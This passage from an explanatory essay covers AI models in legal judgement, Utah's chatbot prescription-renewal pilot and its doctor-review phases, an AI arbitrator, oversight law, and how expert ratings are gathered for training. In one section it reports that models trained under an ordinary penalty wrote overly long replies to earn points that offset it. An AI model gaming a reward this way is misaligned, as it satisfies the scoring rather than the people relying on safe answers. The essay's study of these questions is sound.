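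Another explanation is that GPT-5.6's training data included accounts of the cases, which had all concluded and had public recordings or footage. Tu and colleagues gave the participants false names, withheld the outcomes and didn't let the models search the internet, so a model couldn't look up the answer. But it could still identify a well-known case from unusual facts and reproduce its outcome from the training data. Scores on cases decided after a model's training data ended would be much better evidence of judgement.

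Even without this problem, the benchmark would measure whether models agree with courts, not whether the courts were right. The New York bail researchers could check a judge's decision to release a defendant against what the defendant then did, but no later event shows that a three-year sentence should have been two years.

Tu and colleagues also tried to teach the balance to Qwen3.8-27B without retraining it. In their system, separate agents establish each element of the offence from the evidence. Another agent then decides the case using stored notes on what courts have done in similar circumstances. Qwen came closest to the court's judgment in 109 cases with this system, compared with 70 without it. Removing the notes on circumstances shifted its errors towards the statute's default, while removing the structured fact-finding shifted them towards unsupported grounds. So a model can apparently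 learn some of how courts treat circumstances from past cases, at least well enough to imitate their outcomes.

### When breaking a promise pays

JusticeAxis can compare a model with courts' decisions. A client who asks a chatbot for advice usually has nothing to compare the answer with, and may not notice that it depends on a moral view.

Suppose a supplier has promised goods to a buyer who would lose $2,000 without them, and another customer offers the supplier $2,500 more for the same goods. The supplier could break the first contract, pay the buyer $2,000 in compensation and still be $500 better off. Economists call this an efficient breach. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contract left the supplier free to choose between performing and paying. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the buyer in a way that money alone can't repair.

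Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a 2025 working paper in which he and Matthew Krzus gave five AI systems this kind of choice and collected 158,388 decisions. On the same facts, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap.

A business that chose between these models on price or speed would also be choosing, without realising it, between Holmes's and Shiffrin's views of breach. So would a developer who used one as an automated grader. If a trainee lawyer writes a memo recommending breach, GPT-5 might well consider the advice sound and Claude Opus 4.1 might mark it down. However, Rizner and Krzus tested the models' advice, not their grading.

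Telling the models to act as the client's attorney had a different effect on each. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of advising breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. When Rizner and Krzus added a liquidated-damages clause, in which the parties agree in advance on the compensation for a breach, the rate rose by 8.9 points on average. Human subjects in an earlier experiment had reacted the same way, perhaps because putting a price on breaking a promise makes it seem acceptable.

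Rizner and Krzus's paper comes from Filevine, a company that sells legal software. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A good lawyer would also discuss reputation, future dealings with the buyer and the cost of a lawsuit with a real client before recommending anything. But a gap of 96 points is too large to blame on the wording of the question, because all the models received the same facts. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model they used and check important advice with several systems. This would at least reveal the disagreement, although the client would still have to decide how much keeping a promise matters.

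### Filling gaps in a contract

Interpreting a contract seems a more promising task for a model, because the parties had actual intentions and the document contains evidence of them. Courts often have to supply a term that the parties left out. Legal scholars have long assumed that the rest of the contract offers little evidence of what that term would have been. On this view, a judge fills the gap mostly with general legal defaults or her own preferences.

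In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well people and language models could predict contract terms that parties had really negotiated. They were shown the contract with the term hidden and a situation in which it would matter. Laypeople were right about half the time, roughly twice the rate expected from chance. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers reached 59%, and language models reached 88%.

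Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success reflects general knowledge of how such deals usually work, and one third reflects the particular contract. Accuracy fell when they withheld the contract, and the predictions moved in one party's favour when they rewrote terms to give that party more bargaining power. This shift suggests that the models were not merely relying on a memorised copy of the original contract. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

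The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. This was still better than any human group. But a party that bargained hard for an unusual term needs the court to get it right, and a model would probably sound just as confident when it got the term wrong.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, also from 2026, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models aren't ready to interpret legal texts for judges. They were responding to earlier proposals, including one by Arbel and Hoffman, and to judges who had begun experimenting with the models. One federal appeals judge had asked chatbots whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

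They object that the results aren't reliable. When they reran examples from the proposals, small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often changed the answer, sometimes enough to alter who would win. They also argue that even a consistent prediction about text doesn't necessarily measure what a contract means, just as surveying cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun might give very consistent results without measuring that temperature.

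Hiding a known term addresses the second objection well, because it gives researchers a correct answer to check against. Arbel and Hoffman also report that different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer, which helps address the first. But a hidden term isn't quite the same as a missing one, because the parties thought about the hidden term, bargained over it and drafted the rest of the contract to fit. If a contingency never occurred to them, the contract may contain fewer clues to what they would have wanted. Arbel and Hoffman argue that many unwritten terms are probably just as recoverable, except on points where the parties deliberately disagreed.

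Grimmelman and colleagues raise a further objection that applies however accurate a model is. People accept a judge's decision partly because she has worked from the legal materials to a conclusion and given her reasons. A language model can write a persuasive opinion without having done that work, so such an opinion is no longer good evidence that anyone has. Posner similarly said in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. He and Saran suspect the same of judges, but a higher court can question a judge's reasons and hold her responsible for them.

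Arbel and Hoffman's proposal avoids some of this conflict. They want courts to treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side can challenge, and they suggest that parties name the model in the contract. That seems sensible when the question is what the parties would have agreed to. It would work much less well for disputes over whether one side behaved reasonably or whether a breach was wrong, because there is no unstated term to find. The breach study shows that models can disagree widely on such a question even when they agree on all the calculations.

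### How much should a good advocate matter?

A judge usually hears both sides before deciding, and should be willing to change her mind. But if she always sides with the better speaker, the party who can afford the better lawyer will win. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) set out to measure where language models acting as judges fall between stubbornness and gullibility.

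They used 15 real appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Several language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Other models acted as judges, who read the facts and some of the arguments and then chose a winner.

Suppose a model judge sides with the appellant 70% of the time when the appellant has the stronger advocate, and 40% of the time when that advocate switches sides. The facts and the law are the same, so the advocates account for the 30-point difference. Researchers also need to reverse the order of the arguments, because a model that tends to favour whichever side it reads last could otherwise seem to be swayed by the stronger advocate.

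Suttle and Lillis review earlier research, which found that larger models and models built to reason step by step are harder to persuade, and that models are easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. Most of that research used a single persuader. Suttle and Lillis tested models with a single persuader and with two advocates arguing against each other, and found that a model's apparent persuadability differed between the two. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists one persistent user will also resist a skilled advocate in a two-sided dispute.

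Published appeals may also be in a model's training data. A model that has memorised how a case ended may repeat that result whatever the advocates argue, and so appear more independent than it is.

A 30-point swing is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, since good advocates presumably sway human judges too. The reason for the swing matters, because a judge should be moved by a precedent that only the stronger advocate found, but not by a more confident tone. Suttle and Lillis therefore separate the legal content of the arguments from their style, and compare the models' reactions with human experts' ratings of the same arguments. Those ratings are a better guide than the size of the swing, although experienced judges couldn't agree on these cases.

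## What has happened where such decisions were handed to machines?

None of the experiments with model judges decided a real case. Since January 2026, however, a chatbot from Doctronic, a New York start-up, has been assessing real patients in Utah who ask to renew prescriptions. Utah law reserves the decision to renew for licensed professionals, but a 2024 statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator jointly suspend such rules for one company during a limited trial.

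Renewing a prescription takes less judgement than writing one, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The remaining decision is whether anything has changed that means the patient should stop taking it.

### From request to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a chatbot handles prescription renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines,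 allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. After comparing the answers with clinical guidelines, it either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The system should refer the case to a doctor if the database shows a different dose from the label, or if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. However, if the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, the patient gets an email address for technical support.

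The original drug list had 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also left out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum says kidney tests matter, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

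The agreement had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would review every decision before a renewal went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system would send renewals itself and a doctor would review them all afterwards. After that, doctors would check 5–10% of renewals each month, so most would go out without a doctor ever seeing them. The agreement listed rates to track, such as how often doctors agreed with the system, but didn't set a threshold the system had to meet.

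The state has since tightened the first step. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. This is an improvement, but 250 prescriptions is a small sample for detecting rare harm. Even if none of them involved a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. The groups may also be too broad. If they match the nine classes on the drug list, renewals of aspirin would count towards letting the system renew apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner.

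### The first five months

In *TechTarget's Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's five-month results appear as percentages of percentages. Per 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

| | Doctor content to renew | Doctor wanted more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| System escalated | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

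The 9 in the second row are escalations that the doctor considered overcautious. The 6 in the first row are renewals for which the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

The system and the doctors therefore agreed on 85 requests in 100. Corrected for chance, their agreement gives a kappa of about 0.62, close to that of two physicians marking medical flashcards in the German study described earlier. But those physicians marked the cards independently, whereas Utah's doctors were reviewing a recommendation the system had already made.

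Of the two kinds of disagreement, an unsafe renewal is the more serious because it may injure the patient, while an unnecessary escalation delays her and takes up a doctor's time. Doctors wanted more information or a closer look in 25 cases, and the system missed about a quarter of them. Those misses, about 6 in every 100 patients, would not necessarily have led to harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that after about three months, Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Those were the company's own ratings, though it used a published method.

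In the last phase, doctors would still see the escalated requests, where the system has already detected a possible problem. If its accuracy stays the same, the system would renew 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 65 that a doctor would have questioned. A random check of 5–10% of renewals would include only three to six of those 65, and the patients might already have taken the pills. Random checks work well for estimating how often the system makes mistakes, but they protect very few of the patients affected.

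### Facts the reviewers never saw

The reviewing doctors used the information the chatbot had gathered to decide whether a renewal was appropriate. If the chatbot did not record that a patient had developed kidney disease, the doctor probably wouldn't know about it, and would agree with the chatbot because both lacked that information.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a full medical record might show that a hospital has stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data, or that a patient taking a common antidepressant has a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. Some information isn't in any record. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, says in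 *Straight Arrow News' Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal, a doctor has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

The office decided against requiring access to the patient's full record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude the people who most need an easier way to get their medicines. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason.

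The office mainly argued that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the chatbot with an ideal doctor, but the office admits that the defence is incomplete, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and earlier test results matter most in long-term treatment. The results also don't measure how often a second doctor would question renewals approved in the usual way, which is the comparison we need.

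They don't show what happened to the patients either. At three months neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not know that anything is wrong, or may not connect it with her prescription renewal. Better access could prevent a lot of illness by reducing missed doses, which might outweigh some mistakes, but the office hadn't yet collected robust evidence of that benefit.

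### Would a doctor catch the mistake?

People checking a machine's work tend to accept proposals they wouldn't have made themselves, which researchers call automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

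That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received recommendations without planted errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Experience seems to help professionals resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

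Neither experiment involved prescription renewals, and a doctor who is formally checking a new system may be more suspicious than one asking it for help. But Utah's 91% acceptance rate could still be too high if seeing the system's recommendation first made reviewers less likely to notice problems. If they overlooked half the problems they would have found on their own, the 6 doubtful renewals per 100 requests should have been 12. The state could test this by having a second doctor decide some cases before seeing the recommendation, or by including test requests with a known problem.

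### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, asking it to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every renewal because doses, side effects and other medicines change, and that otherwise a patient might spend years on a treatment that no longer suits her. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, told the news agency AP that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months.

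The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the board had only an advisory role. They also objected that board members had acted outside a public meeting.

The first point answers only part of the objection. Full review made the trial safer in April, but the board was worried about renewals without a doctor, which the first phase was meant to prepare for. The board's position also has a weakness. If doctors often approve renewals from a queue, as the state claims, the letter's account of careful reassessment describes good practice better than usual practice.

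More specific complaints had more effect. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticised particular drugs on the list, and in May the AI office proposed a rule for each. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the chatbot would have to ask about bruising, blood in the urine, recent use of aspirin and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor if any answer was "yes". Patients on these drugs would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines. As with MYCIN in the 1970s, experts could state useful rules once they had a concrete proposal to criticise.

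### Who is responsible for a bad renewal?

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, argued in a commentary described by TechTarget that the contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. The contract preserves a patient's right to sue, but the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in *Becker's Hospital Review*, reported a fee of $4 per renewal, so the limit would usually be $200.

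The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the second. Its rules now bar companies in these trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and require them to carry insurance or set aside their own funds. Doctronic had already bought malpractice insurance for the system. An injured patient therefore has a reasonable chance of compensation, though a court would still have to decide what counts as carelessness by a chatbot.

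Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". That claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the doctor relied on the system and didn't deal directly with the patient. It would be unfair to punish a doctor for a decision she never saw, but the promise means that her name on the prescription protects patients less than they might assume.

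Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system that would hold AI products to common standards before they treat patients. He told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The company had offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, conducted by its own scientists. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints and did not test whether a patient should stay on an existing drug.

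Many models already answer medical licensing questions well enough to pass, so a written examination wouldn't fill this gap. Doctors also have to practise under supervision before they work alone, and Utah's first phase resembles that stage of their training. But a trainee doctor has already been through medical school, whereas Utah began with very little independent evidence about the system. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, told AP that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, so federal approval hasn't provided that evidence either.

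### From renewals to acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more trials, which *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes as a possible route to treatment without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults with stable conditions. Expect Fitness will use questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes, then use those codes to choose home exercises for pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two large health systems have signed agreements for future trials.

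The third company, Nolla Health, goes furthest, because its software examines a patient and writes the first prescription. *HealthDay's AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software then scores the acne from clear to severe, considers the patient's health and chooses among eight creams and gels.

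The system can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must refuse or escalate if a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Any one of these facts is enough reason to do so, so the state could write it as a rule. The likely side effects of the creams, such as redness and peeling, are also mild compared with bleeding from a blood thinner. But the app might mistake another skin condition for acne. This risk is new, because with a renewal a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

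Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, check the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then check at least 10% a month. The state's rules require two doctors to review independently in the first stage, but HealthDay mentions one. To leave that stage, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have stopped. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short, although the two tasks aren't directly comparable. After a severe adverse event, the company must report to the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

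Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company greatly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah moved from renewals to diagnosis in nine months, but Nolla needed a separate agreement, so this isn't quite scope creep. The state also seems to have learned from its dispute with the licensing board. Nolla met the board before it was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the AI office treats any extension as a new decision.

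### A construction dispute on paper

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The arbitrator began with construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and to have their case decided on documents alone. Using only documents avoids having to decide which witness to believe, one of the hardest parts of judging.

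The association developed the software using more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. The software organises the claims and evidence, shows the parties a summary they can correct, and then drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

Letting the parties correct the summary is a good way to catch missing facts. A builder knows whether the software has overlooked an invoice and has every reason to point it out, whereas a patient renewing a blood-pressure drug may not realise that her recent stomach illness matters. But the parties to the arbitration can't check how the arbitrator will weigh the facts, and a persuasive draft may influence her as the recommendations influenced the doctors in Pakistan. Testing for this would mean comparing how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome with how often they would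 have reached a different one without a draft.

The association and Utah both removed much of the difficulty before the software started work. The association picked kinds of dispute with many precedents and excluded cases that depend on a witness's manner. Utah picked drugs that had often been prescribed before and excluded those that are easy to abuse. Both also limited what the software could do. Doctronic's can only continue an existing treatment, and the arbitration software can only propose an award.

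Arbitration and prescription renewal differ most in when a human steps in. Every arbitration case goes to a human arbitrator, while Utah plans for most renewals to reach a doctor only if the software flags a problem or the patient or pharmacist raises a concern. Arbitration warrants more caution because American courts usually won't overturn an award just because the arbitrator misread the law, whereas a doctor can stop a drug after 30 days.

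### Accuracy and accountability

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help judges apply the law to the facts, and similar systems used in arbitration. Developers will have to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. Article 14 requires human confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

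These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in settings such as courts and arbitration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them.

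California takes a narrower approach. Since 2025, its law has let health insurers use software to approve a treatment, but only a licensed professional can decide that one isn't medically necessary. This means a human makes the decisions where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient. Utah's final phase does nearly the opposite, because the system can approve a renewal alone but must refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

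People give two reasons for keeping a human involved, and each calls for a different arrangement. If the reason is accuracy, somebody should test whether the human and the machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone, because accuracy doesn't justify keeping a human who makes decisions worse. The two together may not do better. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm, for example, made no fewer mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone.

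If the reason is accountability, a lower error rate doesn't settle the matter. A patient who was harmed may want an explanation, and the public may want a careless professional to lose her licence. Insurance provides only compensation. To answer for a decision, a person needs enough time and information to make it, and the power to refuse. Without these, someone takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Utah has avoided some of that unfairness by protecting its named prescribers from discipline, but a doctor who never saw the renewal still can't explain it to the patient.

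## How should feedback be collected when the right answer depends on the case?

The doctors who reviewed Utah's prescription renewals could judge only what the chatbot had written down. Experts who rate answers for a training set are usually in the same position. Someone has decided in advance what they will see, what they can say about it, and what happens when they disagree. These decisions determine how much of the experts' judgement reaches the model. Most of them take up experts' time, so a developer can't choose the most careful option everywhere.

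### What the rater knows

Missing facts are probably the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. Physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed about twice as often when the patient had left out information that would have settled the uncertainty.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested giving evaluators the context that a vague query leaves out. In one of its examples, the best reply to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. Language models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers for 1,881 vague queries, about nine per query. The researchers then picked one consistent set of answers for each query, and people and language models compared pairs of replies with and without this context.

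With context, agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among the models. Raters also cited style less often as a reason for their choices, and the winner changed in some contests between two chatbots.

The gain for people is modest, and context may not account for all of it. Raters who received the context had to check both replies against every follow-up answer before choosing one, while the others chose immediately. That extra step could itself have made them read more carefully. The raters were also members of the public recruited online. Still, *Context Does Matter* (2024) also suggests that context helps, since crowd workers in that study agreed more when they saw more of the conversation leading up to a reply.

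Raters also need to have the same facts the model was given. If they know that a feverish baby is three weeks old and the model wasn't given the age, they will mark its reply down for not taking the age into account. A developer therefore needs some cases where both are given the baby's age, to test the advice, and others where neither is, to test whether the reply includes a question about it.

Raters should also be able to answer "I can't judge this without knowing…" and name the missing fact. Answering this way takes a few seconds and shows the developer what to add to the case. If they have to choose a verdict anyway, two doctors may assume different ages for the patient, and their votes will look like a disagreement about medicine.

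### Doctors, patients and law students

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had three physicians judge each of 7,034 medical comparisons, mostly of replies on which ordinary users had already voted. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the comparisons and split two to one on the rest. These votes imply that two physicians picked at random would agree about 70% of the time. Physicians agreed with the users' original choices 60–64% of the time.

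Doctors disagree with users only somewhat more than they disagree with one another. User feedback still isn't a safe substitute for doctors' feedback, because the disagreement rate gives the same weight to a user who prefers the friendlier of two good replies as to a user who prefers a soothing reply over a reply telling him to go to hospital.

Patients and clients are better judges of some things than professionals are. A frightened parent knows whether she found the sentence telling her to go to hospital, and a client knows how much risk he will accept to get a deal signed, but neither can reliably tell whether the advice is correct. It makes sense to ask doctors about safety and accuracy, and to ask patients what they understood and what they would do next. If a developer asks both groups for an overall score instead, the average will combine answers to different questions.

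HealthBench's physicians showed no sign of agreeing more within their own specialty, although the test was poor. This somewhat weakens the case for paying specialists. Generalists could do most of the rating and refer cases that are beyond them to specialists.

*LegalRewardBench* used five master's students to check preferences between answers to Chinese legal tasks. They worked from rubrics based on reference answers, which is reasonable for reciting a statute but would be much less so for advising a client on which concession to make in a negotiation.

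### Reasons, severity and trade-offs

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records more than an overall preference. Its rubrics separate safety violations from ordinary quality and from extras such as empathy. When two replies are compared, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Ordinary quality decides only if the violation counts are equal, and extras decide only if quality is equal too. Good advice about fluids therefore can't make up for failing to send a feverish newborn to hospital, as it could when the points were simply added.

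When Geng and colleagues replaced this veto with an ordinary penalty, their reward model's safety score fell from 90.3% to 82.7%. Elsewhere they give the full model's safety score as 88.5%, so the real drop may be smaller. They also report that models trained with the ordinary penalty wrote very long replies, apparently because these could earn enough points to offset the penalty.

However, a veto can wrongly reject a good reply. One user asked the model to answer as a doctor about an aunt with liver cancer. A reply gave careful, sympathetic advice but mentioned that it came from an AI, so it failed a veto rule in the machine-written rubric for breaking character. A medical expert pointed out that the disclaimer was a safety feature, and the team rewrote the rule. They could fix it because the expert had explained the objection, whereas from a low score alone they would have learned only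 that something was wrong.

Counting violations also ignores how bad they are. A reply with one potentially fatal error beats a reply with two lesser ones. Experts should therefore grade the harm as well as report it. A feedback form for two medical replies could ask:

- Which reply is better for this patient?
- What is the worst harm each reply could plausibly cause: none, minor, serious or life-threatening?
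- Which aim decided your choice, for example avoiding a missed heart attack or avoiding needless tests?
- Which sentence in the reply mattered most?
- Which fact about the patient, if it were different, would reverse your choice?

People sometimes invent reasons after they have chosen. Developers can check for this by asking experts what would have changed their choice. If a doctor writes that she would have chosen differently for a patient over 60, the developer can change the patient's age and show her the case again some weeks later. If she switches, the developer also gains a pair of training cases that differ only in age.

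Geng and colleagues report that an expert needed about 30 minutes to compare two replies and check them against a detailed rubric. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours with one rater each and 15,000 hours with three, which is more than seven years of full-time work for one person. The physicians were paid $4 per comparison, or $8 an hour. At $150 an hour, the 15,000 hours would cost a developer $2.25 million.

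ClinAlign was far cheaper. Lyu and colleagues report 632 hours of physicians' time at $24 an hour, or about five minutes per comparison. But three physicians voted on each comparison and at least two then reviewed a rubric for it, so each vote or review took about a minute on average. Even if the 632 hours cover only the rubric reviews, each review took about two minutes. That is very little time to read a patient's question, two long replies and up to 20 criteria, so haste may explain some of the split votes.

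### Three experts and two replies

Suppose three experts score two replies from 1 to 5, where 1 means dangerous.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Reply B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |

Reply A wins if the replies are compared by their mean scores, but B wins if they are compared by their lowest scores. If each expert instead votes for the reply they scored higher, A wins two to one, and the record no longer shows that one expert thought A was dangerous.

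Each method reflects a judgement about what matters. With the mean, one expert's high rating can offset another's warning, which is fine for tone but hard to defend for safety. The mean also depends on the number assigned to each rating label. If the developer scores "dangerous" as −5 instead of 1, A's mean drops to 1.33 and B wins, although no expert has changed their mind.

Using the lowest score gives every expert a veto, including a careless one. If each expert mistakenly gives the lowest score to 2% of replies, a panel of three will wrongly reject about 6% of them and a panel of ten about 18%. Adding experts therefore makes this method reject more replies, whether or not the replies are dangerous.

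Statistics can't determine which method is right, because that depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a needlessly cautious reply. A sensible compromise is to average scores for clarity and tone, but set a reply aside when one expert reports serious harm and a second, after reading the first expert's reason, agrees that the danger is real.

Lyu and colleagues took the majority vote, which overruled one physician in about 3,150 comparisons. GPT-5.1 then received the winning choice and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for it. One physician suggested corrections, another checked the result, and the team accepted the rubric only when both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round and the rest passed by the third, with an average of 1.34 rounds per rubric.

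This checks the criteria thoroughly, but the vote had already settled which reply the criteria should favour. If the outvoted physician had a good reason, the reviewers would not learn of it from this process.

The physicians' revisions seemed to help. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the same small model that wrote the bloated reply about the baby's fever, and its HealthBench score rose from 40.6 to 46.9 with the unrevised rubrics and to 51.0 with the revised ones. However, on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model did slightly better when trained with the unrevised rubrics (85.3 against 81.7). The HealthBench gains may overstate the model's improvement, as they do for other models trained on rubrics.

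A developer can keep more of the information in a split vote by training on the proportion of experts who chose each answer. If the data record only that A beat B, training with the Bradley-Terry formula keeps widening the gap between their rewards for as long as it continues. If the data record that two thirds of the experts chose A, the gap settles at the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which best fits that split. The gap then reflects how narrowly A won, but not the experts' reasons.

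### Calling in a senior colleague

Geng and colleagues had two physicians independently judge each case in their test set and brought in a third, more senior physician when the two disagreed. If the third physician simply casts a vote, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Consulting the third physician only on disagreements takes less time, however. At ClinAlign's rate of disagreement, two physicians would split on about 30% of comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons would need 11,500 physician hours instead of 15,000.

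Asking two physicians instead of three saves work but hides some disagreement. When three physicians would split two to one, the dissenter has a one-in-three chance of being the one left out. On that basis, about 15% of ClinAlign's comparisons would have looked unanimous with only two physicians, even though the third would have disagreed.

A senior physician contributes more when she reads her colleagues' reasons. If one of them overlooked that the patient is pregnant, she can correct the mistake. But if they disagree because they want different things, as the psychiatrists did with the chatbot, her ruling only shows whose view she shares. Jafari and colleagues argue that better calibration wouldn't have removed the psychiatrists' disagreement, and having someone more senior decide wouldn't have removed it either.

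The experts in ProMedical checked replies against criteria they had been given and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, while the physicians in ClinAlign chose between replies and reached 0.47. Because the tasks differed, these figures don't show that one group agreed more about what makes a good reply. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on consensus limits their method in controversial areas of medicine where guidelines are ambiguous. The senior physician should therefore be able to label a case "disputed" and leave both views on record.

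### Predicting the spread of scores

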